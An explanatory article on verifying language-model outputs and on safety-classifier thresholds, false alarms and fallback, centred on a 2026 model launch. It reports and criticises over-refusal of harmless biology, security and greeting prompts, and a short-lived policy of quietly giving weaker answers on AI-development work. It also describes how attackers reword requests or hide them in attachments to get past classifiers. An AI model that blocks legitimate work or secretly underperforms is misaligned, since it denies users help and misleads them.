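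The probes did worst on summaries. Detectors that work from the wording can also miss a claim that reads like a fluent paraphrase of the source but has no basis in it. More generally, accuracy depends on how common errors are. About 35% of the test answers contained unsupported material, but for the two models that made such errors in only about 10% of their answers, the larger probe's F1 fell to about 40. An operator whose model makes few such errors can therefore expect a larger share of the flags to be false alarms than the headline score suggests.

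Tests on artificial errors overstate detectors' accuracy even more. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), a trained detector reached an F1 of 99.6 on errors that a model had been asked to make, but only 66 to 69 on errors that models had made naturally. Asking a language model to judge the answer was competitive with specialised detectors in this study, unlike in Rathmayr and colleagues' test, where the judges were fairly small.

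Even a perfect groundedness check would show only that the answer agrees with the source. If the airline changed its fee yesterday and nobody updated the document, an answer giving the old fee would still pass.

### Calculators, records and formal policies

A calculator can check a model's arithmetic but not whether the model used the right method. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested models on US tax returns, including one for a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000. The model applied the tax brackets, 10% of $16,550 plus 12% of $9,450, and got $2,789. This answer would pass a calculator check because the arithmetic is correct. But for incomes below $100,000, the tax authority requires people to look up the amount in a printed table, which gives one figure for each narrow band of income. Models used the brackets instead of the table in 15% to 20% of the test cases, often missing the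 official figure by $5 or less. A program that looks up the amount in the table would catch all of these errors.

Databases can check recorded facts in the same way. The hiring assistant's software can look up a nurse's licence number in a register and get a definite status, as long as the register is current and the number belongs to that nurse. A citation index can confirm that a court case or article exists and that the title, date and authors match. If the index has no entry, the reference may be invented or the index may be incomplete. A match doesn't show that the case supports the sentence citing it. That requires a groundedness check against the text of the case.

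Written policies are harder to check against because their rules interact. Amazon offers a service that translates a policy into logic and uses a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* explains the service with an invented park. Low-season entry costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value, but seniors who use credits get only 25% off.

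A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, the price is

(37.50 × 0.60 + 10) × 1.10 = $35.75,

which is too much. With credits, the fee before tax is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. The visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash, which comes to

(9 + 23.125) × 1.10 = $35.34.

The senior can get in after all. The solver found this case and reported that the chatbot's answer was consistent with the policy but did not follow from it. An and colleagues also asked two Claude models to judge the answer, and both wrongly accepted it.

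The solver's logic is reliable, but the language models that translate the policy, the question and the answer can make mistakes. The service therefore has three models translate each exchange and by default gives a verdict only if all three versions agree. In a test on 1,689 statements, it approved 179, of which 10 were wrong. An and colleagues describe this as 99.4% soundness, which counts wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, but 5.6% of the approvals were wrong. The system approved only 14.9% of the correct statements, while a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge approved 35.4% of them but also approved 35 wrong ones.

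A verdict of "valid" also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to justify handing in homework late. The service may return "valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. The service needs the complete answer, so it cannot check text as the model writes it. It only reports its findings, so the application has to handle them.

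### What to do when a check fails

**Retrying** suits random slips. Suppose each answer fails with probability 0.1, independently of earlier attempts. The first attempt always happens, a second is needed 10% of the time, a third 1% of the time, and so on. The expected number of attempts is

1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.1) = 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

If each answer has an independent 10% chance of failing the check, and the application retries until one passes, 100,000 requests require generating and checking about 11,100 extra answers. If the application stops after three attempts, about 100 requests (0.1³ of the total) remain unresolved.

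Failures on repeated attempts are rarely independent, because the model usually gets the same prompt, documents and schema each time. If the documents don't contain the answer, the model won't find it there by trying again. In the extreme case, one request in ten always fails and the others always succeed. With a limit of three attempts, 100,000 requests would then take an average of 1.2 attempts each, and all 10,000 difficult requests would remain unresolved.

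Repeated attempts also give the check more chances to miss an error. If the model's answer is always wrong and the check independently misses 10% of wrong answers, the chance that the check approves one within three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Operators should therefore set a low limit on retries and change something between attempts, such as the documents or instructions given to the model.

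**Repair** does this by telling the model what was wrong. It works well for form. Tam and colleagues improved scores by having a model reformat outputs that software could not read. Repairing content is harder. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tests a checker for text that models write from structured data. For Claude Sonnet, a second round of repair added only 0.77 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.22 to +2.81, so the designers allow only one round. All 841 claims that still failed after the first round broke rules on types of claim, which suggests that the remaining errors were systematic.

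A model can also pass a check by writing less. In one *VERITYGATE* comparison, a version without organised evidence had 26.1% of its claims approved, compared with 19.7% for the version with evidence, but it gave readers fewer verified claims per text (1.29 against 1.60). An operator who tracks only the pass rate would choose the less informative version. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accordingly measures both how much of an answer survives repair and whether the result is grounded.

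**Abstaining** is better when a false answer would do more harm than no answer. Amazon's service abstains when its translations disagree, returning "ambiguous" instead of "valid" or "invalid", according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. If one missing fact would settle the matter, the application can ask the user for it. The park's chatbot, for example, could ask whether the visitor is willing to buy credits.

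A **warning** keeps the answer available but leaves the user to judge it. It is most useful next to the doubtful claim, with the relevant passage, because a general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't tell the user what to check. For decisions with serious consequences, the application can send the answer and the same evidence to someone who knows the subject.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes HAIMEDA, a system that combines several of these measures to help experts write damage assessments for medical devices, a regulated kind of report. Fixed rules check the input data. After the model writes the text, a second stage uses rules and language models to look for unsupported claims, and the operator can trade accuracy for speed. The system turns each finding into feedback that the expert can use to revise the report. The whole system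 can run on local computers, so confidential case files need not leave the organisation. Only the fixed rules give guarantees, and the designers still want the second stage to catch more unsupported claims without raising too many false alarms.

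## Setting the blocking threshold and counting false alarms

Classifiers that screen for dangerous content usually produce a probability of harm, and the operator decides how high that probability must be before the system blocks a request. Lowering this threshold lets less harmful content through but blocks more legitimate requests. To reduce both kinds of error, the operator needs a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

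### What each error costs

Suppose the classifier gives a request a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *M* be the cost of missing a harmful request and *F* the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the system lets the request through, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If it blocks the request, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should block any request with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and at 9,999 times it falls to 0.01%. A provider worried about biological weapons may well choose a threshold near 0.01%. It would then be right, by its own estimate of the harms, to block a request that had a 99.9% chance of being harmless.

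Nobody can measure *M* for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the provider has to guess. *F* varies between users. A student who wants a definition loses a minute, while an engineer dealing with a break-in may lose an hour when time is short.

Some designers instead penalize false alarms more heavily than misses. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a prompt filter for services where people ask about laws and regulations. Its formula adds a penalty for false alarms, so each one counts more than twice as much as a miss. The penalty helps set the confidence at which a fast check passes a question to a slower one, subject to a limit on the average delay.

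The threshold rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten requests with a score of 10% is harmful. Chen measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy at 13.11% for a simple filter based on word counts and 1.12% for the tuned model. But about 61% of the prompts in that test were violations. Harmful requests are far rarer in live traffic, so the same score there would mean a much lower probability of harm.

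### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a system handles one million exchanges, ten of them harmful, and a check catches nine of the ten. The table shows what happens at two false positive rates.

| | 0.05% false positives | 0.38% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 500 | 3,800 |
| All flags | 509 | 3,809 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 0.24% |

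At the lower rate, about one flag in 57 is correct, and at the higher rate about one in 423. These rates match figures that Anthropic published for its weapons classifiers in 2026 and 2025, although neither figure was strictly a false positive rate.

A check that is usually wrong when it flags something can still be worth running. At 0.05%, it causes about 56 false alarms for every harmful exchange it stops. That many false alarms are worth accepting to block a working recipe for a nerve agent, but not to block an insult.

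But the operator should be careful about what else it does with a flag. If each exchange came from a different person, closing every flagged account would punish 500 innocent people to catch nine guilty ones. Reviewing the flags by hand at five minutes each would take about 42 hours at the lower rate and 317 hours at the higher rate.

An operator choosing between two thresholds should compare the additional false alarms with the additional catches, because averages can mislead. Suppose a system screens one million harmless exchanges, and lowering the threshold catches a tenth harmful exchange but raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38%. The system now averages 380 false alarms per catch, but the tenth catch alone adds 3,300.

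### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic faced this choice when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. A request must look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

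The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier's boundary is set well within the range of harmless requests, an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor jailbreaks of this kind. In one, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that several weaker models could also find. Anthropic still retrained the classifier to block the technique, and the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

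Anthropic later published the four categories of cybersecurity request that its classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
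| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic prohibits some things that it admits defenders regularly do, such as testing whether an intruder could evade detection, because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. Penetration testing is in the second category because a legitimate test imitates an attack.

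Classifiers find it particularly hard to separate the second category from the third. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models can find, since defenders benefit from fixing them, but it wants to block the discovery of flaws that only top experts could otherwise identify. A request to review some code may look the same in both cases. The boundary between the categories also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model.

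These categories determine what counts as a false alarm. Anthropic counts it as an error if the classifier blocks someone who is fixing a known bug, but not if it blocks a penetration tester with a signed contract, because Anthropic intended that block even though the tester's work is legitimate. A false positive rate based on these definitions will therefore understate how much legitimate work security professionals lose.

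### Biology at launch and after August

For biology, Anthropic began with a much cruder boundary. Its earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. According to the launch announcement, Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work.

One test involved adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to deliver gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Models of Fable 5's class, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

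Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and rerouted to a less capable model. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

In August Anthropic released a new version of the classifier. It had added detailed exceptions for harmless uses to the classifier's constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology, and clinicians could use it for more of their work.

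Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that draws finer distinctions. It also checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate. Without that rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from a more accurate classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

The block on virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed in place. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, adds drug design to the list and still advises against using Fable for professional biology research. Because Anthropic intends to block these subjects, a classifier with no false positives could still repeatedly block a toxicologist's questions.

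### What "less than 5% of sessions" means

Anthropic stated in the launch announcement that the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. Some press reports instead gave 0.05% of queries. That figure is not in the announcement, but it matches the rate Anthropic had published for an earlier classifier on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

One figure is a share of queries and the other is a share of sessions, and a single flag is enough to count a whole session as flagged. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 queries would have a 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of at least one. The two figures would therefore be consistent if sessions were very long, but for sessions of 20 queries the chance would be only 1%. In practice, flags are not independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses is likely to ask another.

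The 5% figure includes both correct flags and false alarms. Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request to quantify the refusals.

An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks are distributed. Suppose 4% of sessions are about biology, and the classifier interrupts all of those and 1% of the rest. The average is 4.96%, which still fits "less than 5%".

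### Who got blocked

An outside test around the time of the launch found a similar pattern. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes sending the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, but Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
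|---|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the tester chose half the questions from the life sciences and chemistry. With so few questions per subject, chance could explain the difference between high-school biology and virology, but not the gap between those subjects and philosophy.

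Benchmark scores show the same effect. By default, Fable 5's API refuses flagged prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered the model's overall score from the testing company Vals only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Most of the complaints came from people in the professions one would expect. Claburn describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at an institute within the Gates Foundation. Famulare wrote that the safeguards switched models on the first turn of essentially every session, including one where the only input was "hello!". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, reported that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger them. Another user could not get help editing a security architect's CV.

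Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Even security leaders who wrote a letter defending the model called its guardrails a "source of humor in the cyber community" (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

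People whose requests went through had no reason to post about it, so these complaints show who was affected but not how often. Some of the faults were short-lived. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after launch but was getting a normal answer by the time the article was published.

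Some blocks are also hard for users to explain. According to Anthropic's help page, the classifiers check everything the model processes, including stored memory, web results and files. An attached document or a web page the model found can therefore trigger a block even when the user's question is harmless.

Blocks aimed at people developing AI models were even more concentrated. According to Claburn, Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all the affected requests came from those organisations, and each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would be affected.

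At first, Anthropic did not tell these users that it was making the model's answers worse. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it to find its limits, while a hidden one can target a narrower range of requests and cause very few false alarms. After protests, Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and agreed to notify users. It warned that they might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, according to Fortune (2026).

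Security workers still face frequent blocks. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks with all three Fable versions. The page lists biology, distillation and AI development as the areas with the lowest false positive rates as of September, which implies that the cyber classifier's rate is higher. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider cyber safety margin than its predecessor but reported that it had fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, which suggests that the classifier itself had improved.

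### Over-refusal benchmarks

Developers can look for such problems before launch with over-refusal benchmarks, sets of harmless prompts that a system should answer. XSTest, for example, includes questions such as how to kill a process on a computer. In Chen's comparison, the false positive rate on XSTest was 7.2% to 12.4% for a group of guard models that includes Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and 4.8% for a group of faster ones.

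A model may refuse harmless prompts even without a guard, so it helps to measure refusals with and without one. Li and Zhan did this for LLaVA 1.6, a model that accepts images, and found that adding existing guards substantially increased its refusals of XSTest prompts.

Chen built a more specialised benchmark from Chinese legal and compliance questions. Many of the questions mention crimes for innocent reasons, such as to ask whether a certain kind of online post would break the law. Before training on such material, one model wrongly flagged 85 of the 238 harmless questions in the test (35.71%), and another flagged 215. After training, the first model wrongly flagged only one. It made seven errors across all 607 test questions, so it must have missed six of the 369 violations (1.6%).

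This improvement initially lowered the model's accuracy on a broader Chinese safety test of 2,100 questions, from 60.33% to 56.81%. Mixing general examples back into the training raised it to at least 64.10%. An operator who tunes a classifier to stop one group's complaints should therefore retest it on other users' requests.

A benchmark score does not translate directly into a rate of complaints, because designers fill these tests with prompts that are likely to cause mistakes. A guard that fails 7% of XSTest would normally block a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. The tests are also too small to measure very low rates. A guard that made no errors on 238 harmless prompts could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 1.3%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 0.05%, a tester would need about 6,000 harmless prompts without an error.

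The bigger weakness is coverage, since a test built around alarming words would not include "hello!" or a question about giraffes. The MMLU questions did expose the problem in biology but not the one in security, where Fable 5 answered all 15 exam questions while professionals were complaining about blocked work. Passing an exam on computer security is different from doing the job. The best predictor is probably a trial on recorded or live traffic from the affected professions, with results reported separately for each.

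### Whether to launch with broad blocks

Anthropic's defence of the Fable 5 launch is that waiting for a better biology classifier would have kept the model from programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked user still got an answer from Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, so a biologist was usually no worse off than before the launch. Anthropic could also narrow the block later, but it could not take back a weapon design once someone had it. Real traffic helps Anthropic narrow the block, and the company says it stores Fable conversations for 30 days partly to find false positives.

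The argument is weaker for API customers, who get no substitute answer unless they have set one up. The MMLU tester also warned that a single block can stop the whole job when several agents work together.

It is weaker for cybersecurity too. According to Anthropic, low-risk requests include tasks that other models and tools can already do, so an attacker who is refused can go elsewhere. Blocking these requests makes sense only because the classifier cannot reliably separate them from more dangerous work. It also does the most harm to defenders, whom Anthropic says it wants to help.

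Critics can also point out that Anthropic set the launch date itself. It has said its priority was to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even if that meant overly broad safeguards. The company gained revenue from an early launch, while the false alarms mostly hurt biologists and security workers. It could have reduced the unfairness by publishing block rates for each field at launch, so that a biology department could see how often requests in its field were blocked before buying access.

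Broad blocks are easier to justify in biology, where a single miss could be catastrophic, than in routine security work. Even in biology, the justification depends on how soon the provider narrows the blocks. Anthropic took about eight weeks to fix most of the false alarms on everyday health and biology questions, and Fable 5 was suspended for nearly three of those weeks.

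## Choosing what happens after a request is flagged

The harm from a false alarm depends partly on what the system does next. Suppose a security engineer asks an assistant to explain a flaw in their company's login page and write code that demonstrates it, and a classifier flags the request. The operator can respond in at least seven ways.

| Response | What an honest user learns | What an attacker learns |
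|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request failed, but not why | This wording does not work |
| Refuse with a reason | Which subject caused the block, and so what to change or whom to ask | Which check to get past |
| Answer in part | The harmless part of the answer, and what is missing if the answer mentions it | Where the limit lies |
| Fall back to a weaker model | An answer, and which model wrote it | This wording does not reach the stronger model |
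| Ask for more context | What information would help | What kind of story to invent |
| Delay for review | The answer may come later | The same as from a refusal, but more slowly |
| Quietly give a worse answer | Nothing, and the user may rely on the answer | Little, unless the attacker tests the answer |

Most of these responses show whether a particular wording got through, so an attacker can keep rewording the request until one does. Giving a reason that names only a broad subject adds little to this risk, because the attacker already knows that the request is about hacking. It does help the engineer, who may not know whether a security rule or a software fault caused the block. Quoting the phrase that triggered the classifier would help the attacker much more.

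A partial answer works when the safe part of a request can be separated from the risky part. The assistant could explain and repair the login flaw but leave out the demonstration, as long as it says so. Asking for context helps when a request is ambiguous, but an attacker can lie.

### Fallback on Claude's Fable models

Fallback means sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. On the Fable models, the subject of the request determines which model takes over and whether the customer pays for the blocked attempt.

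| Subject of the flagged request | Model that takes over | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Dual-use biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | None | Yes |

Cybersecurity requests probably go to Opus 4.8, the older model, because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 may redirect requests for exploits or penetration testing to Opus 4.8. Sending them to Opus 5 first could therefore cause a second block. Opus 4.8 also has safeguards, and if a request fails there too, the user has to edit it.

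By default, Anthropic's apps automatically send a blocked request to a weaker model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. The flagged request remains in the conversation, so it may trigger Fable's classifiers again on the next turn, even if the new question is harmless. Anthropic advises users to edit the flagged request before switching back.

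If the weaker model handles the rest of a task after a flag, a single flag early in a long task can affect hours of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal occurred and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, closer to the 82.7% of Opus 4.8 than to the 88% of Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without those safeguards. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be due to chance.

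Falling back to another model reduces performance less when each question is independent of the others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When Opus 4.8 answered those questions instead, the combined score was still 53%, the highest recorded at the time.

Text the user did not type, such as the contents of an attached file, can also trigger a fallback. If the classifiers checked only the typed message, someone could put a forbidden request in an attachment and type "do what the file says".

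### Refusals through the API

Developers have to set up fallback themselves. If they don't, the API returns a refusal with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and usually a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Earlier refusals came with no message, and developers had to write one for their users, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*.

A refusal arrives as a normal response with a success status code. Monitoring software that counts only errors will miss it, so a company's requests could go unanswered for weeks without an alert. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and successful fallbacks separately and setting an alert for the difference between them.

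A developer can name up to three replacement models, which the API tries in order, or let Anthropic choose the replacement. The setting does not apply to model calls that a tool makes, so a developer whose agent delegates work has to set up fallback for each helper. If the replacement model is overloaded, the user still gets the refusal.

If the block interrupts an answer that the application is displaying as it arrives, the second model continues from the text already sent. If the application is waiting for the complete answer, the API discards the partial text and the second model starts again.

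After a fallback, the API sends later turns of the conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Anthropic does this to reduce cost, since the first model would predictably decline again on every turn. To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash (a short code computed from the text) instead of the text.

The rule against extracting reasoning can block requests from developers who are following good practice. Some add a "reasoning" field to the JSON schema so that the model can reason before it fills in a strict format. On models with this classifier, such a field can trigger a refusal with no recommended fallback. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind the answer, or using the API's own summary of the model's reasoning.

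### The hidden limits of June 2026

When Fable 5 launched on 9 June, it handled requests about building frontier AI models differently. If the system detected work such as designing AI chips or infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively and without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a passage of the 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests.

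The original passage, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three possible methods: modifying the prompt, using "steering vectors" to shift the model's internal activations, and further training that changes only a small part of the model.

Anthropic restricted this work because it thought Fable might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break those terms. It acknowledged that it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

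Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Ready (2026), who owns a small travel site and trains models for it, describes the problem in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If Fable gave bad advice on that work, Ready could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had applied. The line between frontier research and ordinary product development was also unclear, since small companies now train and adapt models that would once have been research projects.

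Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, and that this would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Goldman (2026) reports both objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

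Within 48 hours, Anthropic apologised and announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. This met Ready's objection but not Howard's. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic said visible safeguards would cause more false alarms because they are easier to work around.

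### Whether hidden safeguards can be narrower

Anthropic's argument for hiding the limits is sound but incomplete. If each rewording of a forbidden request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. With a visible safeguard, that person knows at once which one worked, but with a hidden one they have to work out which of 300 plausible answers are the three or so at full strength. A provider with a visible safeguard can compensate by blocking a wider range of requests, which means more false alarms.

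Hiding limits from users gives less protection when the answers are easy to test. A novice might never notice a poor answer about training infrastructure. A rival AI company, the kind of user Anthropic was most worried about, has engineers who can run the code and measure the result, so the hidden limits would have worked best against the people least able to build a frontier model.

A low false alarm rate also doesn't capture the harm to users who never trigger the safeguard. Anthropic had estimated that a hidden limit would affect 0.03% of requests. In a million requests, it would weaken 300 answers, but anyone doing related work would have reason to doubt the rest. thezvi argues that visibly switching models in ten times as many cases would be less disruptive. Opus 4.8 would then answer 3,000 requests, and each answer would be labelled. The comparison is hypothetical, but it is consistent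 with the reaction in June, when many people who were unlikely to be affected said they could no longer trust the model.

thezvi also makes a point in Anthropic's favour, which is that every AI company already limits some answers in ways users can't see, through training. But a developer who tests a model before adopting it will find many of its trained weaknesses. A limit that switches on only when a classifier suspects a certain kind of project may not appear in those tests at all.

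Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Users can't report false alarms they don't know about, and nobody outside the company can check the estimate of 0.03%. Visible safeguards draw complaints, which the provider can use to make the safeguards narrower. Anthropic has published no false positive rate for the visible limits on AI development, so it's unclear how many of the extra false alarms it warned of occurred.

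### Who pays for a blocked request

Charging for blocked requests is another way to discourage attackers from testing a visible safeguard. In June, a refusal that came before any output was free and did not count towards the customer's rate limit, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. An attacker could therefore reword a request any number of times at no charge, as long as the classifier stopped each version before the model began to answer.

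Every refusal now counts towards the rate limit, and Anthropic charges for early refusals in the three categories marked in the table above. It says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose these categories because they have low false positive rates. A few short prompts cost little, so the charge matters mainly to someone who automates thousands of attempts.

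In every category, a customer whose request is blocked partway through an answer pays for the prompt and the text already produced. The customer also pays for the fallback answer, at the second model's rates. Anthropic usually credits the cost of storing the conversation again for the second model, but the credit does not cover the blocked attempt.

Charging honest specialists for a refusal is hard to defend. Anthropic often blocks toxicology questions on purpose, so a toxicologist may pay for a refusal from Fable and then for an answer from Opus. Users can avoid the double charge by selecting Opus from the start, but only once they have learned which subjects Fable blocks.

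### How OpenAI reroutes, delays and refuses

OpenAI has also switched models without clear notice. In September 2025 it was testing a system that moved emotional or sensitive ChatGPT messages to a different model, one message at a time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025), but The Decoder pointed out that users got no notification.

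In early 2026 OpenAI rerouted high-risk cybersecurity requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a notice telling users about the rerouting, which so far appeared only in a test version of the command-line program but was due in other versions within days. Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the Trusted Access programme.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI moved towards delaying responses to flagged requests. In June, it described a message telling Codex users that a request needed additional safety checks and could take longer. If the answer passed the checks, it continued. Otherwise the user saw "This content can't be shown". During the wait, some users could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but weaker model, and OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user.

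A delay gives the second check time to clear a legitimate request, and the user then gets the stronger model's answer. But OpenAI may also apply the checks to a whole account after many risky-looking requests. This can slow every request to the affected models, including those unrelated to security or biology. The account-wide checks have no fixed duration, and new flags can extend them.

Developers using OpenAI's cyber models through the API can get the error code "cyber_policy" and lose access for seven days. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer who sends a separate identifier for each end user may be able to limit the suspension to one person instead of the whole organisation. Anyone who needs access back sooner can appeal to support.

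OpenAI lets users report a mistaken block with a thumbs-down button and contact support if blocks keep recurring, according to *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Anthropic also collects reports through a feedback button, and in June it pointed API customers to an appeal form as well. These reports may improve the classifier later, but neither company promises a quick human decision on the blocked request. Someone with a deadline is usually better off rephrasing the request or using another model.

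Appeals against warnings can be just as unsatisfying. In the OpenAI forum post *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, sergeykomlev asked for enough detail to learn from a cyber abuse warning and reported being told only that the decision stood. In another post, *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 complained that an automated reviewer had "just said 'No'". Two forum posts can't show how often this happens, and OpenAI may have had evidence that the users did not mention.

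### What a block message needs

A useful message gives the user enough information to decide what to do next. For the security engineer, it might read:

> Fable did not answer because a safety check flagged possible offensive cybersecurity. The attached file triggered the flag, not your message. This does not mean you broke the rules. Opus 4.8 answered instead and will continue this conversation unless you switch back. You were not charged for the blocked attempt. You can report a mistake by quoting request 4821.

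Anthropic and OpenAI provide several of these details in their notices, API responses or help pages. The most useful addition would be the source of the flag. Anthropic's API has no separate field for it, so a developer may have to remove files and search results one at a time to find the cause. Naming the file would help an attacker somewhat, but the attacker could also identify it by removing it and trying again.

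The message should also include:

- whether the same request could succeed after a change, or the provider blocks the whole subject
- whether the user should discard any text already on the screen
- how long a restriction on the account will last, if there is one
- where a professional can apply for wider access

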